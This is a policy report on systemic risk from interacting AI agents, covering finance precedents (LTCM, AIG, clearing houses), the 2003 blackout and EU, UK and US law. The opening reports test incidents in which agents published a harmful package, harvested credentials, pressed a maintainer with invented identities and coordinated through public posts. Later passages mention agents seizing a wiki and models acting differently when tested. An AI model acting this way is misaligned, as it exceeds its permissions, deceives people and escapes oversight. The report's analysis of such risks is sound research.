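No published case shows ordinary coding agents spreading a fault through all these steps. But in the summer of 2026, agents in two hacking tests reached the real software supply.

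Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first case. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm, had left access open. One model, Mythos 5, published a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before PyPI's automatic checks removed it.

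One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check for malicious code. The model used it to obtain login details and get further into the company's systems. An agent's output had compromised another automatic system with no person in between. The model thought the scanners were part of the exercise, and Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

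The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the second case in August. Its testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer (the person who decides which changes to accept), who refused.

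The agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. As in the attack on Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to work separately made contact, this time through an ordinary public website.

Both tests asked agents to hack, under conditions that ordinary users do not get, so they are weak evidence of how often a coding assistant would behave like this. They are better evidence of how well the safeguards work. PyPI's checks limited the damage but took an hour, which is a long time if agents install updates within minutes. Human review stopped the harmful code completely. AISI found no harm in its own case, but it warns that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and by people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

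People do not always notice when software has been tampered with. In 2024, someone gave attackers a hidden way into XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance before it reached most systems, because logging in had become slightly slower.

Human review may also become harder to sustain. If a maintainer can read ten proposed changes a day but starts receiving 100 because agents write them, the maintainer must either leave 90 waiting or let agents do some of the reviewing. Letting agents review removes the safeguard that worked in AISI's case. Another safeguard, which doesn't depend on reading every line, is to open unfamiliar code only in an isolated environment, as one suspicious member of the public did with the agent's code.

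### A label that follows a welfare claimant

In the second scenario of Darius and colleagues, both citizens and public offices in a welfare state use agents. A citizen's agent applies for housing benefit. The office's agent estimates the risk of fraud and labels the citizen "high risk", perhaps because their postcode is common in past fraud cases. The tax office and the employment service then receive the label without the data behind it or how often such labels are wrong, and their agents treat it as a fact about the person.

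Because the offices use similar data and methods, their agents tend to reach the same conclusion, and this agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are committing fraud, and an agent flags 90% of them but also 5% of the honest applicants. It flags 90 fraudsters and 495 honest people, so only 15% of those flagged are guilty. If a second, equally accurate agent assessed the applicants independently, 77% of the people flagged by both would be guilty. But if the second agent copies the first or repeats its mistakes, the figure remains 15%, and an official who treats the matching flags as independent evidence will be wrong about most of the people flagged by both.

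The label can also lead to evidence that seems to confirm it. If two districts have the same rate of fraud but one receives 80% of the checks, about 80% of the detected fraud will be in that district, which seems to justify checking it more. In the scenario, people who expect trouble then stop applying, and the agents treat the fall in applications as a fall in need. By this point, several separate assessments have become a lasting score that no office decided to create.

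Darius and colleagues know of no interacting agents in this field and describe their analysis as prospective. Their real cases involved simpler systems. One was SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that combined data from several public bodies to produce risk labels, which could pass to other authorities. The Dutch authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods and did not tell people about their labels. A court stopped it in 2020.

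Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits. The scheme then demanded repayment. A Royal Commission called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The harm came from one bad calculation, so the case shows that an automated error can affect many people, but not that interactions between agents would make the harm worse.

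Apparently no one has simulated the whole welfare scenario either. The closest evidence is an experiment in which groups of language models developed shared conventions without central coordination. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) mention it in an essay on interacting agents. The result makes it plausible that different offices' agents could settle on a common idea of who looks suspicious, but the experiment did not concern benefits or fraud. The researchers also note that no framework requires AI developers to test how their agents behave with other developers' agents, even though the agents would interact this way if offices used different suppliers.

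Most people would keep receiving payments throughout the scenario. By the economists' test of whether people can still get the service, the scenario becomes a systemic failure only if many eligible people lose their benefits or give up claiming them. The existing safeguards are caseworkers, appeals and courts. But Darius and colleagues expect overworked caseworkers to trust the agents' verdicts, and people can appeal against a label only if they know about it. Even if someone wins an appeal at the housing office, the tax office and the employment service may still have copies of the label, unless each copy records where it came from.

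## Whether dealings between sophisticated parties need supervision

There is a serious case for leaving sophisticated parties, such as a payments company and a cloud company, to their contracts, even if AI agents carry out most of their dealings. Such companies employ engineers and lawyers to bargain well. Few people object when the law intervenes for a welfare claimant, because the claimant cannot bargain with the offices whose AI agents share a fraud label.

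### The case for leaving them alone

If the payments company in the washing-machine example worries that an outage at its cloud supplier would stop its agents, it can ask for a lower price, a penalty for every hour offline or backup capacity in a second data centre. It knows better than any official what an hour's outage would cost it, and it can sue if the supplier breaks its promise. An official who overrode their terms would probably make at least one side worse off, since both had agreed to them.

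Derivatives are contracts whose value follows something else, such as an interest rate. In remarks published by the Federal Reserve (2000), Alan Greenspan, then its chairman, said that professionals trading privately negotiated derivatives did not need the protections that small investors get, and that contract law gave them redress if someone cheated them. American Banker's *Fed Chief Hints Favor For a Bill that Limits Derivatives Regulation* quotes him as saying that American institutions had lost a negligible amount when dealers defaulted.

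Supervision could also make firms less careful. If an official has approved a supplier, its customers may stop checking it themselves. On this view, governments should concentrate on protecting households, which have neither the time nor the expertise to negotiate with a payments company.

The heads of four American agencies, including Greenspan, largely agreed in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). They called market discipline the rule and government regulation the exception, and judged that business failures had generally cost little compared with the benefits of a market economy. But they accepted that regulation becomes necessary when prices leave out some of the costs to society. Both sides can accept that principle and still disagree about how often it applies.

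### What two expert firms leave out

Suppose two firms each gain 10 from a deal that has a 1% chance of going badly wrong. If it does, each firm loses 100 and outsiders lose 5,000. Each firm expects to gain 10 − 1 = 9, so both sign. The expected loss to outsiders is 50, so the deal's expected total value is 18 − 50 = −32.

| Chance of an accident | Each firm expects | Outsiders expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
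| 0.1% | 9.9 | −5 | 14.8 |
| 1% | 9 | −50 | −32 |
| 5% | 5 | −250 | −240 |
| 12% | −2 | −600 | −604 |

The firms will sign whenever they put the chance below 10%, but the deal is worthwhile for everyone combined only if the chance is below about 0.4%. Better engineers would help the firms estimate the chance more accurately, but the firms would still leave the outsiders' loss out of their calculations and would sign whether the estimate was 1% or 5%.

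The same gap affects safety measures. Suppose each firm could spend 2 on a safeguard, and the safeguards together would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. Each firm would save only 0.5 on average, so neither would buy one, although outsiders would save 25.

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that people who suffer from an activity can pay to stop it if bargaining costs are low enough. In theory, the outsiders here could offer the firms 20 to drop the deal, and everyone would be better off. But bargaining may be impractical, because the outsiders could be thousands of cafés and households that have never heard of either firm.

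The example depends heavily on the size of the outside loss. If an accident cost outsiders 500 instead of 5,000, their expected loss would be 5, the total would be +13, and the firms would be right to go ahead. With a 1% chance of an accident, the deal does more harm than good only if the outside loss exceeds 1,800. Nobody has measured the chance of an accident or the size of the outside loss for dealings between AI agents. The argument therefore supports supervising dealings that could stop a service many people rely on, but not ordinary purchases such as office chairs.

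### Whether outsiders could sue instead

Liability is attractive because no official has to estimate the risk in advance. If courts made each firm pay half of the outsiders' loss, each firm's expected result would fall by 25, from 9 to −16, and it would refuse the deal.

Liability works only if the firms can pay. Suppose each has assets of 300. After losing 100 in the accident, each has 200 left, so the outsiders recover at most 400 of their 5,000 loss. Since a firm cannot lose more than it has, each still expects to gain 10 − 3 = 7. Liability would stop the deal only if each firm had at least 1,000 to lose.

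The outsiders must also prove who caused the harm. Even if the firms had unlimited money, they would go ahead if victims could trace fewer than 36% of such accidents to them. Tracing is especially hard when many agents each contribute a little. In the bond market example, ten funds sold £180 million between them, and if any one of them had not sold, the other nine would still have sold £162 million. Each fund could argue in court that prices would have crashed without its sales.

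A court could raise damages to make up for accidents that nobody traces, awarding five times the loss if victims could trace one accident in five, but larger awards would leave more firms unable to pay. Compulsory insurance is more promising. An insurer that covered the whole outside loss would charge at least 50, which is more than the two firms stand to gain, so the deal would not happen. But insurers rely on losses not all happening at once, and a fault in a shared model could bring thousands of claims on the same day.

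Liability can even discourage firms from looking for problems. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a firm that monitors its AI closely produces evidence that it knew of a risk, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. A court could treat the failure to monitor as negligence, but it would first have to decide how much monitoring is enough, which is much the same question a regulator would face.

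### The hedge fund that nobody added up

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates. It began 1998 with $4.8 billion of its investors' money and by the end of August held more than $125 billion of assets, mostly bought with borrowed money. A fall of about 4% in the value of those assets would have wiped out the original capital. After Russia defaulted on its debt that August, investors rushed into the safest assets, and LTCM lost $1.8 billion in a month.

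The firms that dealt with LTCM were among the most sophisticated in the world. About 75 had lent to it against securities, and about 50 had derivatives contracts with it. Most held collateral that covered what LTCM owed them at the time. But the President's Working Group found that none of them provided an effective check on the fund as a whole. Each could see only its own trades with LTCM, and the accounts LTCM gave them showed little about where the fund's risks were concentrated.

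If Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had defaulted, its counterparties would all have tried to sell their collateral and replace their contracts in the same falling markets. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties could lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. After talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 firms instead put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for more than 90% of the fund.

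*Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, blames the creditors for failing to enforce their own standards. It cites too much trust in the reputations of the fund's partners, lax lending in good times, and competition for the fund's business. This weakens the claim that expert firms know their risks, but the externality is a separate problem. A bank that had judged its own exposure perfectly would still have had no reason to consider the losses that its rush to sell imposed on others.

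CNNfn's *Fed chief defends bailout* (1998) reports that Greenspan told Congress a collapse of the hedge fund LTCM could have hurt the economies of many nations and people with no direct link to the fund. Sixteen months later, he argued that professional traders did not need protection. The two statements are consistent, since the first is about outsiders and the second is about the traders. A rule may therefore be unnecessary for protecting the parties to a deal but still useful for protecting everyone else.

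LTCM is imperfect evidence because the feared disaster did not happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* notes that economists disagreed about the nature of systemic risk, and even about whether it exists. The rescue worked because a handful of large creditors could meet in one building, which thousands of deployers whose agents had failed together could not do. But LTCM was dangerous because it had borrowed so much. Most AI agents do not borrow, so the loans and guarantees behind AI data centres are a closer parallel.

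### The exemption of 2000 and the fall of AIG

In 1998, Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed supervising privately negotiated derivatives. According to American Banker's *Capital briefs: regulators would leave OTC derivatives alone*, other regulators and the industry objected that this could drive an $80 trillion business overseas. Any national rule for AI agents could also drive them overseas, and they can move faster than a trading desk can.

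In November 1999, after Born had left, the agency heads' report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), recommended an exemption for such contracts between financial institutions. The U.S. Treasury's *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Over-the-Counter Derivatives Report* describes the recommendation as unanimous and lists lower systemic risk among its aims. That aim was reasonable because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* explains, traders feared that a court could declare their contracts illegal, which would itself have caused chaos. Congress broadly followed the advice in 2000. Ten years later, Gary Gensler, then head of the same commission, listed the reasons people had given for leaving these markets alone, starting with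 the claim that the traders were "sophisticated" (Gensler, 2010).

The American insurer AIG showed how much can go wrong in dealings between sophisticated parties. It had sold credit default swaps, which pay out if a bond or loan defaults, on more than $500 billion of assets. The buyers included some of the world's largest banks. Many had negotiated terms that required AIG to hand over cash if the insured assets lost value or if its own credit rating fell. In September 2008 both happened, and AIG could not meet the demands for cash. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

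Those terms protected each bank, but the terms together drained AIG's cash, because each bank had negotiated without knowing how much AIG might owe the others on the same day.

The exemption was only part of the cause. Falling house prices would have caused heavy losses under any derivatives law, and AIG also lost billions by lending out securities owned by its life insurance companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, supervised AIG as a company but did not stop the build-up of risk. The case is therefore also a warning against supervising companies without following their contracts.

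The relevance of AIG's credit default swaps to AI agents depends on the kind of dealing. A credit default swap leaves a promise outstanding for years, so promises can accumulate unnoticed. When a purchasing agent buys a washing machine, the obligations end within days. Nvidia's guarantees for data centres, some of which do not take effect until 2028 or later, look much more like AIG's business.

### What clearing houses changed

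In 2009, the G20 governments agreed that traders should pass standardised derivatives through clearing houses and report all derivatives trades to databases that regulators can read. Each side of a cleared trade deals with the clearing house instead of the other side. Suppose firm A owes B £60 million and B owes C the same amount. If A fails, B may be unable to pay C. With a clearing house, B's two positions cancel out, and the clearing house owes C the £60 million. It draws first on the security deposit, or *margin*, that A had to provide. If that runs out, it uses some of its own money and a fund that all its members pay into.

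Critics say, with some justification, that clearing houses just concentrate risk in one place. In 2018, a single Norwegian electricity trader's default cost the members of Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm about €107 million, roughly two-thirds of their common fund. Clearing houses can also spread stress by demanding more margin from everyone when prices swing.

Clearing houses did better in a larger crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH closed out its $9 trillion portfolio of interest-rate contracts using only about a third of the margin Lehman had provided. Nobody knew that AIG was a single point of failure, whereas supervisors know that a clearing house is one and can require it to hold enough money.

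The role of a clearing house for AI agents is harder to see. Margin works for derivatives because traders can price them every day. Nobody can calculate the right deposit for an agent that might pass on a wrong stock figure or a hidden instruction. A hub that relayed every message could also spread errors, as the star-shaped teams did when the error started at the centre. The reporting duty would be easier to apply to agents, because it requires only that someone record what was agreed and add it up. Even so, regulators took years to get derivatives data they could combine, because firms had filled in the same fields in different ways.

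### The blackout that made voluntary rules compulsory

The blackout of 14 August 2003 is a precedent that did not involve borrowed money. Power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so its staff did not realise how serious the situation was, and neighbouring operators could not see enough of its network to help. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

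The companies involved were all experts, and their industry had been writing voluntary reliability standards since 1968. A utility in Ohio that spent less on cutting trees kept the savings, while much of the harm from a blackout fell on people as far away as New York. In 2005 Congress provided for compulsory standards, which took effect in 2007 with fines of up to $1 million a day. They covered areas including trees near power lines, the training of control-room staff and the information that neighbouring operators exchange. Several of these rules concern what one operator owes another, which makes them an early form of interaction-based regulation.

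They have not eliminated cascading failures. In September 2011, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico lost power after a single line failed. The outage spread partly because operators had not studied one another's networks closely enough.

The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Engineers can calculate how electricity will flow if a line goes down, but no formula predicts what a thousand agents will do when a price falls. A grid has a known list of operators who all want to keep the power on, while agents may belong to anyone and compete with one another. Grid standards have also been slow to reach newcomers such as data centres, which had grown large enough to disturb the grid before any compulsory standard covered them, as the sudden losses of demand in Virginia showed.

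### Models, companies, uses or interactions

Regulators can aim rules at different things, and each choice has a blind spot.

| Rules aimed at | What they could catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A model that mishandles dates | Five sound pricing agents that drive one another's prices up |
| Companies | A large developer that loses control of its agents during a test | Thousands of small deployers whose agents all sell the same bond |
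| Uses | A payment agent that skips its fraud check | A wrong stock figure that passes from a shop into the payment system |
| Interactions | Shared suppliers, selling spirals and faults that pass between firms | A single model that helps a novice make a pathogen |

Arbel, Tokson and Lin make the fullest case for the first approach in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They use "systemic" to mean rules for AI as a technology, starting at research and development, rather than rules for systems of interacting agents. They argue that many risks exist wherever a model operates, that separate laws for each use would leave gaps, and that developers cannot control what people do with a general-purpose model after release. Approval before release would also catch some harms that no law had anticipated.

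Arbel and colleagues' argument is persuasive for dangers inherent in a model. It is less helpful when two models that would each pass every test cause harm together, or when the harm depends on how many firms have adopted the same model since its approval. Arbel and colleagues also support rules for particular uses, and do not claim that one kind of rule is enough.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan defended company-based rules in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They would regulate developers that spend very large sums on AI research, partly because the computing power that goes into one model is becoming a poor measure of danger. Such rules can also cover what a company does before it releases anything. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since the agents were still being tested inside OpenAI. Few companies spend that much, so supervising them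 is practical. But a rule for the largest developers does not cover a payments company that connects its agents to a bank's.

Reed and colleagues examine British rules on online content, data protection and finance, as well as the EU's AI Act, and find that most regulation holds firms that use AI responsible for risks that arise elsewhere. A developer may know how its model tends to fail but not where a bank will use it, and the bank does not know the model's weaknesses. They would therefore extend the regulation of those firms' industries to their AI suppliers, either directly or through contract terms that regulators require. Microsoft, a large supplier, funded the research.

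This would close the gap between a bank and its developer, but it would do less to close the gap between a purchasing agent and a pricing agent, because neither owner supplies the other with AI. Reed and colleagues list correlated behaviour as a new systemic risk and recommend supervising whole systems in real time. But they go too far in claiming that people's correlated behaviour is always intentional. Depositors do not plan a bank run together, and the managers of the ten funds did not intend to crash the bond market.

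None of the four approaches can replace the others. If interaction-based rules are worth adding, the externality example suggests that whether they cover a firm should depend more on the loss its dealings could impose on outsiders than on its size. They would cover a small company that routes payments for half the country's shops, but not a huge software company whose agents only schedule its own meetings.

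### Whether existing regulators are enough

Many officials and firms would rather rely on existing regulators. A bank's duty to treat its customers fairly applies whether it uses a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent, so the law doesn't have to change whenever the technology does. Reed and colleagues describe a case that supports this view. When the Dutch tax authority wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, it argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection authority rejected this defence.

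Such rules work well for deciding who is responsible for a known harm to a known person, but less well when every firm has met its duties and the system still fails. Reed and colleagues also find that, in practice, regulators often ask only whether a firm took proper care, because even good governance can only reduce the risk.

The Bank of England's position has shifted. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it was testing whether AI agents might sell in herds. On 30 June, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a conference of central bankers in Portugal that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

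In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) argues that regulators used to ask whether firms could use models well, and now must also ask whether the system can observe and contain what the models do. That is a move from microprudential to macroprudential thinking. In payments, she asks how a customer consents to a series of transactions, who pays for a mistaken one, and how to stop AI companies and payment systems from building incompatible protocols.

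She said in the speech that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed", but she proposed no specific rule. Reuters reported this more strongly, as a signal that AI needs bespoke regulation. She also wants to explore whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. A trading agent's goal might, for example, penalise selling into a market with few buyers. But a firm that gave its agent such a goal would lose money to rivals that did not, while most of the benefit would go to others. This is the same externality, and it suggests that few firms would adopt such goals voluntarily.

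Breeden's colleague Jonathan Hall did not call for new regulation in his November speech. The FCA is adapting its own role. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), promised greater emphasis on competition, collaboration and awareness of risks across the system. An existing regulator could therefore take on much of this work in finance. It is less clear who would do so when a fault passes from a shop's software through a cloud company into a bank.

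### Do regulators know enough?

Reed and colleagues favour wider regulation, but they doubt that regulators know enough, or can learn enough, to say how firms should manage the risks of autonomous AI. They suggest that only the staff of the major AI companies may have the expertise, in which case the law could require those companies to do the analysis. Those companies would then be judging risks that they have a commercial reason to play down.

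Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that supervisors who rely on PDF reports, periodic inspections and face-to-face meetings will not keep up with firms that run on AI. Better technology will not fully solve this, because the data that would reveal a coming crisis often does not exist until after the crisis.

But a supervisor can help without understanding each deal better than the firms do. LTCM's creditors knew their own trades in detail but missed the total across all creditors. Danielsson and Uthemann propose links through which a supervisor's AI could query firms' systems about how they would react to an event. If it queried the ten funds about a 2% fall in the bond price, each fund's system would report that it would sell £18 million. The supervisor could add these up to £180 million of sales, a total that no fund could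 see from its own answer alone.

The answers might be wrong, because an agent's behaviour in a real crisis could depend on what others do first. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. A supervisor would have to compare the answers with what the agents did in smaller shocks.

Another version of this objection is that oversight weakens market discipline. When GAO recommended wider powers over securities firms in 1999, it answered this objection by saying that a badly run firm could still fail, and that its creditors and investors would still lose money. This is convincing as long as governments let such firms fail, which they did not do with AIG.

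### Incumbents, surveillance and uniform rules

Supervision has fixed costs, which burden small firms most. If compliance costs £5 million a year, a company with £10 billion of revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with £50 million spends 10%. These costs multiply if each country adds its own rules, as Reed and colleagues warn. Large AI companies might welcome supervision because it burdens their smaller competitors more.

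But leaving the market alone would not necessarily protect small firms. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the largest banks to gain the most from AI because only they can afford to build their own systems, while most others will have to buy from a few suppliers. Exempting small firms from regulation would lower their costs, but it would also exempt thousands of deployers whose agents might fail together. A regulator could instead put the duty to report on the payments company or cloud company that serves them all. This would spare the small firms most of the work but make them more dependent on those companies.

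The objection that supervision amounts to surveillance of commerce is strongest for household purchases and weaker for dealings between large firms, which have reported their derivatives trades for years. These firms worry mainly about commercial secrecy. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest *federated learning*, in which each authority trains a copy of a model on its own confidential data and shares only the resulting parameters, which the authorities combine into a common model. This reduces the exposure of secrets but does not remove it. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that nobody can trace the parameters back to the data, but researchers have recovered pieces of training data from other models.

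A rule that applies to everyone can make everyone act alike. The ten funds sold together because they all had to keep their assets below ten times their own money. A rule requiring every trading agent to stop buying after a 3% fall would remove the buyers just when they were needed.

Regulators can write rules that avoid some of this. After the first fall, each fund's assets were 12.25 times its own money. If the regulator had temporarily raised the limit to 12.5, none of them would have had to sell. Bank regulators already use a version of this, requiring banks to build up extra capital in good times and letting them draw on it in bad ones. When only the timing of actions matters, a random delay can spread them out, as British rules require on a small scale for car chargers.

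A common rule also gives every firm the same limit to get around. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a bank could use AI to find forms of borrowing that carry the same risk but count for less under the rules. If many banks ask the same model, they may all adopt the same loophole, and they would each appear to be within the limit in the supervisor's figures.

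## What present law reaches

Most of the law that applies to AI agents requires each company to manage only its own AI. How much such a law can do about failures involving many agents depends on who has duties under it, whether anyone has to examine interactions between agents with different owners, and what happens after an incident with several causes.

### Developers of the most capable models in the EU

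Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, to evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

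Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, and it addresses interactions more than Article 55 does. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren notes that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should test for, and that its safety measures include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. But each test covers only one model.

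Nugteren illustrates what such tests can miss with an experiment in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The experiment was about deliberate misuse of combined safe models, so it is weak evidence about accidents between agents.

The Code also requires each developer to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Each developer assigns all four to its own people, so a risk that arises from interactions between two developers' models may not be assigned to anyone at either company.

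After a serious incident, a developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It can be hard to tell whether an incident is serious enough to report. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property.

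OpenAI also told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required this report but may not require one in future cases.

The Code covers less serious events too. Hennis notes that developers must consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, although the Act never mentions near misses. If agents from several owners almost jammed a payment system, each developer that learned of the incident could be prompted to review its safeguards. The Code suggests watching public forums for signs of trouble, which might have revealed the agents on the wiki. Such monitoring would not reveal private messages between a shop's agent and a payments company's agent.

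### High-risk systems and their interactions

The AI Act's most direct reference to interactions is in Article 72(2). It requires *providers* of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Providers are the companies that put such systems on the market under their own name. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure.

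However, each provider analyses only its own system's interactions, and Nugteren finds no mechanism for providers to share what they learn. Many agents also fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories. A household's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, and the household owes no duties because the Act does not treat people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers.

Under draft guidelines from May 2026, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose would count as one system, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a hiring tool into five agents. Nugteren points out that this does not help when agents under separate control cause harm together and none of the arrangements has a high-risk purpose.

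Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the limit is ten days for a death and two for the most widespread incidents. The provider must then investigate its own system, and must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could hide the cause.

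An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed these rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and its official text on EUR-Lex postpones the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, with an original start date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

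Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption suits agents poorly because their behaviour can change without a redesign, as they store notes from past tasks. Nugteren asks for guidance on when such learning should lead to a new assessment.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but no final version appears to have followed. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes one incident. They want the guidance to cover harm from interactions and harm that builds up over many events. One of their examples is a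 cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent to the model.

Better guidance could fix part of this, because the Act is broader than the draft. It covers incidents that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", and Article 73 does not require the system to be the only cause. But guidance cannot add to the kinds of harm the Act covers. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite the German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, but higher prices are unlikely to count as a serious incident however broadly the Commission reads the causal link.

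They also object that the draft gives users, researchers and civil society no way to report incidents. This gap matters more for interactions than for ordinary faults, because an outsider may notice a pattern across several companies that no single company could see in its own records.

Reports can also go to different authorities, because model developers report to the AI Office and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. The Omnibus partly fixes this by giving the AI Office exclusive supervision of certain systems built on general-purpose models, broadly those whose provider also developed the model. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that providers of these systems must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office. If one company's agent runs on another company's model, the reports may still go to separate authorities.

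### Financial firms and their suppliers

Financial regulation does more than the AI Act to address common exposure. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, payments companies and other financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. Before signing a contract for an important service, they must consider whether it would make them too dependent on one supplier. They must also report major technology incidents and, eventually, the causes.

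DORA lets European supervisors oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. In November 2025, they designated the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can inspect these companies and make recommendations, so they can examine what happens if one cloud company fails. But DORA does not require anyone to examine how two banks' agents respond to each other.

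An older rule comes closer to doing so. Since 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to prevent their systems from creating or contributing to a disorderly market, and Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU. A trading firm must therefore consider its program's effect on the market as well as on its own accounts. But the duty falls on each firm separately, and each of the ten funds could have concluded that its own sale was harmless.

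British financial regulators can hold named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business, including those that use AI. Somebody therefore answers for a bank's payment agent, but it is less clear that anybody answers for an outcome that depends on other firms' agents. Reed and colleagues note that the Mills Review, which the FCA published in 2026, warns that regulators may struggle to identify who is responsible for decisions made through AI. They also point out that a person's legal responsibility for what an agent or machine does usually depends on whether that person could have foreseen the risk and what precautions they took.

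Britain has its own rules for critical suppliers to the financial sector, which it calls *critical third parties*. The rules took effect in January 2025 and require suppliers to map their dependencies, test their resilience, and report serious incidents to regulators and the firms affected, but they apply only to companies that the Treasury designates. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the Treasury had not designated any, and urged it to designate AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

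International guidance is less demanding. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and elsewhere, consulted on "sound practices" for adopting AI. According to Reuters (2026), these included limits on what agents may do, human approval for transactions above certain amounts, and controls that treat agents as "synthetic employees". The proposals are not binding and concern each firm's own controls. Requiring approval for large payments can still reduce contagion, because it makes an agent less likely to pass on a costly mistake.

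### American laws on frontier developers

The main AI laws in the United States are state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test the developer designed to provoke it does not count.

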